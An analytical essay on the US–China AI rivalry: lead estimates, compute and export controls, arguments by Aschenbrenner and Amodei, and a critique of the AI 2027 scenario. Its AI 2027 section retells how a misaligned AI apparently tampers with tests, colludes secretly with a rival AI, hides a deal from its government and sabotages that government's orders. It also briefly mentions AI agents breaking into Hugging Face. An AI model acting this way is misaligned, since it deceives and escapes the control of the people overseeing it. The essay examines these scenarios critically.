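# The US–China AI rivalry and what one side's victory would do to the other

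## The rivalry at the end of 2026 and what "winning" could mean

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). American companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) are some months behind and publish many of their models for anyone to use. Both governments consider AI important to their economies and armed forces. Some American officials and executives also believe that a large enough lead in AI would settle the rivalry between the two states, and that the loser would have to accept the winner's terms or might not survive in its present form.

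That belief depends on AI becoming more capable than it is today. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans in every field. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI does most of the work of improving AI, and it could take a developer from AGI to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the early stages are arguably visible already, because AI agents do so much of the engineering behind new AI.

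An intelligence explosion would matter to the rivalry because it could turn a small lead into a large one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this expectation the dominance doctrine and sets out the reasoning behind it. A rival can catch up while human researchers do the work, but once AI does it, the country with the better AI also improves its AI faster, so the gap grows. The leader then uses its AI to develop drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. The result would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on every rival.

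The *frontier lead* is how many months one country's best AI models are ahead of the other's. *Compute* means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips supply. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it. The *entente strategy* is a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI and use it to bargain with autocracies or isolate them. A *preventive attack* is a strike made because the attacker expects its rival to be stronger later.

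### Four things a victory might do

People who talk of winning the AI race often have different results in mind, and at least four are worth keeping apart.

*Regime collapse* means that the ruling party or group loses power while the state survives. In China that would be the fall of the Communist Party. In the United States, where parties routinely lose power at elections, the nearest equivalent would be the end of constitutional government. Falling behind in a technology does not cause either by itself. It would first have to lead to something like a lost war, an economic failure bad enough to split the leadership, or soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

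*State dissolution* means that a state breaks into several, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. It requires both a weak central government and parts of the country that are able and willing to leave. The Soviet Union consisted of fifteen republics, each with its own government and a right to secede on paper. Chinese provinces and American states have no such right, so a crisis that toppled either country's government could easily leave its borders unchanged.

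*Liberalisation* is a move towards civil liberties, the rule of law and competitive elections, with or without a change of rulers. Whether it follows a defeat depends on what the people then in charge want or cannot avoid. A ruling party might loosen its control in order to catch up and still keep power, or it might fall and be replaced by a general without any liberalisation. For the United States, the question is whether defeat would instead lead to more surveillance and emergency powers.

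*Norm export* is the spread of one country's rules, standards and political practices to others. It does not require upheaval in the losing state. It happens when a ministry in a third country buys a system and adopts the rules that come with it, or when companies everywhere build to one country's standard. It may not favour the technological leader, since a country with slightly worse but much cheaper models could attract more buyers.

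A state can also lose a race and suffer none of these outcomes. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon in 1969 and kept its ruling party, its borders, its political system and most of its allies for another two decades. So anyone who predicts that victory in AI will bring down the losing side's government has to explain how, and an explanation for one outcome does little to support a prediction of another.

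### How large is the lead?

The frontier lead is usually measured by counting the months between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with an index that combines many tests. In its data, which run to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. For example, DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released that April. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so any count in months is approximate.

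In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, about eight months behind. Other measures made the gap look almost closed. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap* reported from Stanford University's AI Index that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a similar figure of around 3% in October. These percentages are easy to misread because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero. The March scores were 1,503 and 1,464, a 39-point difference that means voters would prefer the American model's answer roughly 56 times in 100. That is a small lead in casual use, and it is little guide to how the models compare on the hardest work.

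Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But British and American government testers found that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in cybersecurity, The Decoder reported. The British testers had earlier estimated that open models in general trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

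By the autumn the cyber gap had narrowed too. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in critical areas of national security. Its main evidence came from an American developer, which found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American maker had judged it too dangerous for general release. A five-month gap is too close to six months to overturn the older estimates.

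These comparisons suggest a US lead of four to eight months on broad measures and less on some tasks. The gap between the laboratories themselves is probably larger, since the comparisons mostly cover publicly available models and companies may keep stronger ones back. It is also unclear how much China's position depends on American work. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, using American models. A Reuters review, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated versions of the practice in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Analysts consulted for Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) thought that distillation was only part of the explanation and that Chinese developers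 had also become more efficient. The distinction matters for any forecast because a company that learns mainly from its rival's answers can stay close behind for years but will have trouble getting ahead.

### Chips, power, factories and people

The American advantage is much larger in compute than in models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the US share of the world's capacity in AI chip clusters at about 75% as of May 2025, and China's at 15%. Those figures are a year and a half old, and new capacity is built quickly, but Chinese developers still seem short of chips. Huawei designs China's leading AI processors, yet Chinese companies have rented machines made by its American competitor Nvidia in data centres abroad. They would have less reason to do so if Huawei could supply enough processors of the same quality.

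China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which matters because a single data centre can use as much power as a city. It also has the larger manufacturing base and accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, as ciw.news reported from the Stanford index. If AI affects national power mostly through factories and machines, these advantages could matter more than a few months' lead in software.

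It is harder to say which country leads in talent. The United States attracts the most accomplished researchers, while China trains close to half of the world's top tier, by Segal's account. Fortune (2026), drawing on the same Stanford index, reported that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, though more still arrive than leave.

Chinese companies have done best in open-weight models, in large part because their models are cheap. A report by the Center for a New American Security, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026), found Chinese models selling for as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones. The House committees found them in wide use across the American economy, often in products whose customers didn't know where the model came from. The committees read this as a plan to make other countries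 dependent, and they point to a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". But the committees represent one side of the rivalry, and companies would have reason to choose cheap models that work even without a Chinese plan. Either way, the models came into wide use while China was behind at the frontier.

### Controls and talks

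The United States has tried to preserve its advantage in compute by law. It first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Since then, it has loosened some controls and tightened others. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a chip one generation behind its best. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences where overseas data centres would rent Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

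Early signs suggest that the pressure works in the short run. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but better American safeguards against distillation delayed it, and the new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas compute. But scarcity also gives Chinese developers a strong reason to economise. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size.

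China has also proposed export controls of its own. On 16 October 2026 it published draft restrictions on the export of 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The rules would give Beijing a way to hold back its best future work, though they would exempt technology already public through open-source releases.

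The two presidents have also started to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) compares these remarks with China's official record, which is short and adds little detail. It is still unknown what the guardrails are and whether anyone could check compliance.

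### How each government describes the contest

Policymakers in Washington describe AI as a race with a finishing line. Rendall and his co-authors quote Trump's statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and note that in 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). None of these statements specifies which of the four outcomes would follow from victory.

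Chinese leaders talk more about using AI. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets targets for putting AI into industry, public services and daily life, but no deadline for AGI. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi compared AI to a horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and said he wanted it to run both fast and steadily. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary on the speech published by the state news agency Xinhua, added that without reins such a horse may escape human control. China pairs this message with plans for global AI governance and offers of training to developing countries.

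In November the warnings grew sharper. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The essay also criticizes unnamed countries for unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs. In a follow-up, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, Qiushi (2026) called for AI to always remain under human control and for no country to force a single regulatory model on others.

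The essay's significance is uncertain. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs notes that some may take it for the journal's own opinion, that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst, and that the essay does not ask anyone to slow down. The party press had already discussed the subject in January, when the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026).

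### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The American account assumes that both countries are racing for a decisive advantage, which some scholars doubt. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge treats this race as largely an American story, though one that could come true if enough people act on it. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts that AI may at some point become good enough for the leader to hold its advantage indefinitely, but he doubts that the Chinese government has organised itself around that possibility. Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

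The evidence against them comes mainly from companies. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the firms that explicitly aim at superintelligence, although in the headline they cite, its chief executive names AGI as the goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs, whose impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That distinction may not hold for long, because a company that automates its own research has taken the first step towards an intelligence explosion, whether or not it expects one.

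The case that the Chinese state is sprinting to superintelligence looks thin. The House Homeland Security Committee describes heavy losses at these companies, which state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help to cover, but it sees this support as a strategy to gain market share and create dependence. The foreword to its report says America is racing to build superintelligence while Beijing uses stolen work to close the gap. Even some of Beijing's harshest critics in Congress, then, describe a government trying to catch up and sell widely. A secret programme is possible, and so is a change of policy. Chinese leaders who took the *Qiushi* warning seriously might conclude that they should slow the technology down, or that they must not let the United States get there alone.

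## The case for a democratic lead

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that China's Communist Party would make extraordinary efforts to compete once it "wakes up to AGI". He admits that he doesn't know what the party would do with superintelligence, and that it might leave other countries alone. But he thinks the risk is too great to take, given the party's surveillance of its own people, its treatment of the Uyghurs and its designs on Taiwan.

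Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei both want to turn a lead in AI into a settlement with China, but they would offer Beijing different terms.

### A lead that buys time and a treaty

Aschenbrenner first argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the 20 to 30 year technological lead that a US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks while the coalition lost 31. Superintelligence could open a larger gap, because a country that had it could run the equivalent of billions of scientists, all better than the best humans, and set them to military research. Aschenbrenner expects this to produce a century's worth of advances in less than a decade.

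Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks the leader in AI could neutralise them. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he writes, even "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from far better AI.

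The Gulf War supports only part of this argument. The coalition had spent decades building its better weapons and training with them, while a country that had just developed superintelligence would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner answers that automated factories would soon produce the weapons, and that the first superintelligent systems might disable an enemy's forces by hacking alone, but there is no precedent for either.

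A lead would also give its holder time to be careful. Aschenbrenner expects serious trouble in controlling AI during an intelligence explosion, and he wants the leader to be able to use part of its lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months to check its systems. He thinks a two-year lead would allow this, but that with a two-month lead each side would be too afraid of the other to stop. The current American lead of four to eight months is short by this standard, since a six-month pause could use up most or all of it.

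Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty with China to slow AI development would last if the two sides were evenly matched. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months of secret work on AI could produce a decisive strategic advantage, cheating would be far more tempting. He therefore wants democracies to establish a lead before making an agreement with China.

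His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries that gave up the bomb received help with peaceful nuclear technology, and American military power backed the rules. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a similar deal, sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and guaranteeing "noninterference in their affairs". China would accept limits on dangerous AI because it would know it could not win.

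That guarantee seems hard to make believable. An America as dominant as Aschenbrenner describes could break it at any time, and Chinese leaders would know this. He wants the United States to offer it early, partly to head off a desperate Chinese attempt at sabotage. But Beijing would still have some power to resist at that point, and accepting the offer would mean giving that power up.

### The entente strategy

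Amodei was less confident that technology would help his side. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will by its nature promote democracy or peace, since it could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance. He recalls that American policymakers once expected trade to liberalise China, which "very much didn't happen". Democracies would therefore have to work for the result they want. He proposes that they do so in roughly these steps, which he credits to a then forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation:

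1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips and improves its AI quickly.
2. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the machines that make them.
3. It uses the resulting lead, which might be only temporary, to gain clear military superiority.
4. It shares the benefits of AI with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy.
5. As more countries join, its worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain.

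Amodei compares the fourth step to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Such an offer is attractive only if the coalition offers something others cannot get elsewhere. A country that dislikes the coalition's terms could use China's cheap open-weight models instead of joining. The offer would be far more attractive if the coalition's AI could cure diseases or run industries in ways Chinese AI could not, so the strategy probably needs a much larger lead than the United States has today.

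If all of this goes well, Amodei hopes the result will be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama was then arguing that liberal democracy had triumphed for good. The triumph did not last, but Amodei suggests democracies could use AI to make such an advantage permanent. He calls this an optimistic outcome and "very difficult to achieve".

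He also suggests that AI could favour freedom from within each country, assuming democracies already control the most powerful AI. They would use it to counter autocracies' propaganda and to offer people there information services that their governments "lack the technical ability to block or monitor". Repressive governments survive partly because discontented people don't know how many others feel the same way. Amodei imagines everyone carrying an AI that helps them find this out and organise, with the skills of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He expects better health and education to help too, because both tend to go with less support for authoritarian leaders. The change would be gradual and would depend heavily on the uncensored information services, which a government that controls the country's networks and phones would try hard to block.

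In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark called the whole strategy a "suicide race" because neither side knows how to control what it is racing to build.

### From containment to a slower pace

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made Amodei more insistent on the second step. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that one Chinese company had now joined the three to five American ones that could build models at or near the frontier, and he concluded that export controls mattered even more. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic in December, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Communist Party close the gap.

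By January 2026, when Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, his fear of autocracy had become more specific. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. A government with AI police, AI censors and armed drones would not have that problem, and its citizens might never be able to remove it. Amodei thinks the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to this kind of rule.

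A stable balance between the United States and China would therefore not satisfy him. He argues that even if neither could defeat the other, each bloc could repress its own population indefinitely. He also wants to prevent any autocracy from being the first to start an intelligence explosion.

Amodei's remedies go further than they did in 2024. He argues that democracies should refuse to sell China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, and that their intelligence services should use AI "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A coalition with the best AI could then "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses". Denying China chips would also give democracies a few more years to build AI carefully, which is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to make time for safety.

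Amodei ranks democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those who might abuse AI to seize or hold power, and he wants an absolute ban on democracies using it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. A critic in the American magazine Current Affairs found this inadequate, calling his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objecting that he was handing his technology to an American military under a dangerous president. The objection matters for the entente strategy because almost all of the coalition's AI would come from the United States.

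Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models by 2028, and the lead is growing. In the worse one, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by putting AI to use faster and selling it more cheaply. To reach the better future, Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, restrict distillation, and help American companies sell AI abroad.

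The argument for expecting such a large lead is based on compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods. This advantage should grow as AI does more of the research. The shortage of chips could therefore keep Chinese models behind for a long time, even if Chinese researchers are equally talented.

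Events since May have not followed Anthropic's better future, in which China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 to match an advance that American laboratories make in 2028. Anthropic compares that advance to its Mythos Preview, and Zhipu roughly matched Mythos Preview's skill at building cyberattack tools within five months. That result shows how far the United States started from the lead that Anthropic wants, but it is one measure of one skill and came before the American rule on overseas data centres, so it doesn't show that the policies would fail.

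Anthropic expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" with no final winner, and writes that calling it a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. Aschenbrenner had expected a moment when one side had clearly won. Anthropic still considers having the best models the most important part of the contest, but it adds three others: how widely a country uses AI at home, how much of the world runs on its AI, and whether it stays politically stable as AI changes its economy.

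In January Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because autocracies would carry on. By September he wanted to slow the improvement of AI's capabilities, as he wrote in the first of two essays titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposes outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He says this could gain time without giving up "the United States' lead in AI".

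Amodei hopes a slowdown could give safety researchers an extra year or two, but that lead may be too small to allow it. If democracies alone slowed by a year and China kept its present pace, the whole lead would disappear. Chinese developers might also slow down, since some of them learn from American models, and tighter chip controls could slow them further. Otherwise the plan needs China's agreement, and in January Amodei saw no way to get an agreement, because nobody could enforce one.

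Critics objected to the plan for opposite reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. He asked how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little. Anthropic's four-part account of the contest partly answers these questions, since it allows that a country with slightly worse models could win by using them better. But a lead in models achieves less by itself the more those other strengths matter.

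### What would happen to the Chinese government?

None of these writers predicts that China would break up or says the aim is to overthrow the Communist Party. Their positions otherwise differ, and Amodei's has shifted.

Aschenbrenner would leave the Chinese Communist Party in power. His deal promises noninterference, and he asks only that China accept limits on dangerous technology. He describes at length how a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, but does not explain why the party could not do the same at home once it had received the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

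In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei does not name China as the target of the entente strategy. Under the bargain, adversaries would "give up competing with democracies" but would not have to hold elections. He defines "eternal 1991" as a world where democracies "have the upper hand", although the phrase brings to mind the end of the Soviet Union. He expects liberalisation to come separately, through free information and dissidents' use of AI, and to take a long time. A government might accept a bargain that left it in power, but it would have less reason to do so if the same coalition were also helping its citizens organise against it.

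Amodei comes closest to calling for regime change in *The Adolescence of Technology*. An effort to "disrupt and degrade" a government from inside attacks its ability to rule, but he does not say how far this should go or what should replace the government. He also describes a stronger position one could take, that "autocracy is simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. He compares autocracy to feudalism, which became unworkable after the Industrial Revolution. This argument is about which governments deserve to survive, and it includes no account of how the Communist Party would fall.

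Four months later, Anthropic was writing about bargaining. It wants democracies to be able to "achieve favorable terms with authoritarian states". In the better future it describes, the United States gains "significant leverage with which to incentivize cooperation from Beijing" on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The Communist Party still governs China in that future, and Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The outcome Anthropic describes most fully is democracies setting the rules for AI and exporting their norms. It says that it does not want to harm "the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people", but it offers the party no such reassurance. In September Amodei likewise treated authoritarian governments as possible partners in slowing AI down, "to the extent this is possible".

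The change may be partly because Anthropic wrote *2028* to persuade American policymakers to adopt particular laws, while Amodei's essays give his personal views. He has not withdrawn what he wrote in January. Chinese leaders can read all of these documents, and if they believe the real aim is to undermine them from inside, they will find it harder to accept either Aschenbrenner's promise or Anthropic's terms.

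### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, rules against distillation protect its models from imitation, and government help with exports brings in customers. *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* (The Decoder) reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow the industry down. A slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would benefit Anthropic as the leader. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

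The company replies that it has acted on its views even when this went against its own interests. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted regions, wherever those companies operate, and Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer had done so. Amodei writes that Anthropic has argued for regulation and export controls even where the US government disagreed, although many people warned him that the company could be treated unfavourably as a result. He also lists AI companies, including by implication his own, among those who might misuse AI to gain power, and says their governance deserves close scrutiny.

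These costs are real, but by Amodei's own account, Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold during the year in which it took those positions. In a September essay, he wrote that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit" and promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

Anthropic's financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and other companies, such as Nvidia, would earn more if they could sell to China. Amodei dismisses the case for such sales by comparing them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company made the casings. Anthropic's interest is a stronger reason to doubt its judgment of its own conduct than to doubt the argument. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei concedes part of this point. He has committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and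 he wants governments to require the same of its competitors.

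## Two detailed accounts of how one side wins

Amodei and Aschenbrenner explain at length how a country might gain a lead in AI, but say much less about how that lead would change its rival's government. Few others have addressed this question. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the effect of AGI on US–China competition has received less rigorous attention than the technology itself. Two works from 2025 do go into detail. One is a story set from 2025 to 2030, with two endings, one of which includes the fall of the Chinese Communist Party. The other is a set of eight short scenarios from RAND, including one in which America dominates and one in which China does.

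### How America wins in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain and DeepCent, fictional companies that lead AI development in the US and China respectively. The story splits in late 2027, when researchers find signs that OpenBrain's best model is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts the model down and starts again from a weaker one whose reasoning people can read.

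OpenBrain loses its lead by starting again. To win it back, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has. By this point AI does all the AI research in both countries, so talented Chinese researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips.

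China can see that it will lose and wants both sides to slow down. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but they reach no agreement because neither government wants to be seen giving in. By February 2028 OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold, while American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40%. OpenBrain has also worked out how to align its AI. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't stop to fix it without falling further behind, so the party settles for a quick method that seems to work.

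OpenBrain's AI then gives the president three options. He can hold back and let China overtake, make a deal, or race until the United States can crush China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot". The president chooses the last option, which the scenario calls "We win, they lose". He is betting that China won't go to war, or that he could make a deal before a war turned nuclear.

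Both countries build robot factories and robot weapons, and soon both have superintelligence. But America does not win by fighting:

1. In June 2028 American diplomats warn that DeepCent's AI is probably misaligned. Chinese officials suspect a trick and refuse to let them examine it. The officials do run a series of tests that the American AI designed, and their AI passes. The Americans suspect that it tampered with the tests.
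2. In July DeepCent's AI secretly contacts OpenBrain's. It admits that it cares nothing for China and offers to betray the country in return for a share of the resources in outer space. The American AI gets the larger share because its side is stronger.
3. The two AIs draft a peace treaty as a decoy. Both countries agree to replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which exists to enforce the treaty. The same AI also enforces the private bargain. The White House receives a full account of the bargain, while Beijing hears only about the treaty.
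4. Around 2030 large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the party's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, with help from drones, and then elections.
5. Similar events take place in other countries. Countries join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control.

China therefore goes through regime collapse and then liberalisation, and ends up under rules that America sets. It does not break up.

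### What has to be true

The story depends on at least ten assumptions, and more of them concern politics than technology.

| Assumption | Kind |
|---|---|
| AI does all AI research, so the side with more compute pulls ahead | Technology |
| American researchers learn to align superintelligence within months, and Chinese researchers do not | Technology |
| The Chinese AI prefers a safe bargain to a fight | Technology |
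| The two AIs can bind each other through new chips without Chinese inspectors noticing | Technology |
| The US government can merge its leading AI companies into one project | Politics |
| China does not go to war, although it can see that it is losing | Politics |
| The party relies on its AI for defence and advice, and dismisses American warnings | Politics |
| Many Chinese people protest, at a time of fast-rising prosperity | Politics |
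| Soldiers, police and officials accept the coup or cannot stop it | Politics |
| Whoever controls the American AI wants elections in China and not a puppet government | Politics |

If each of these ten had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all ten would hold about one time in nine. The party could also fall in other ways, so this figure isn't an estimate of its chances.

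The fivefold advantage in compute is realistic. It matches the ratio between the two countries in Segal's figures, although several companies split the American share.

The most important assumption is that the Americans solve alignment and the Chinese do not, which is why the party falls. If neither side had aligned its AI, the result would probably resemble the race ending. If both had, the party would have had a loyal superintelligence to help it put down the protests, and the treaty would have been real. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain the difference by saying that OpenBrain used its lead to work on alignment, while DeepCent never had a lead. But Chinese spies steal an entire American model earlier in the story, and they might also have stolen the alignment method.

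The scenario describes the new chips and the treaty in detail but covers the fall of the Communist Party in only a few sentences. It doesn't explain what causes the protests, who takes power in the coup, or why they then hold elections. The two AIs had planned the coup for years, so they may have stirred up the protests as well. If superintelligence is as capable as it is in the scenario, the loyalties of generals and police chiefs might hardly matter, because the AI would control their weapons and communications. Readers who doubt that AI will become so capable have little reason to expect the coup.

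### What the authors say about it now

An appendix to *AI 2027* calls the scenario "a forecast, not a recommendation". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. They do not endorse many of the actions in the slowdown ending and think it makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". They call it their best guess at how humanity could "muddle through", and say Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it. Another appendix leaves open whether the small committee that controls the American AI would give up its power or keep it for good.

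The authors have since revised the timing. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, put real progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace. A later review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%. It still gives 12% as a reasonable figure for China's share of the world's AI compute, and rates the scenario's six-month gap between Chinese and American models as about right.

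But the review concedes that one important prediction about China has not come true. In the scenario's "China Wakes Up" section, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research in mid-2026. In reality, Chinese companies still compete with one another. A divided effort would probably fall behind faster, but it could also make the party harder to betray. The coup in the scenario works because one AI advises the government, serves its armed forces and manages its data centres. If the party used models from several companies, more than one model would have to turn against it.

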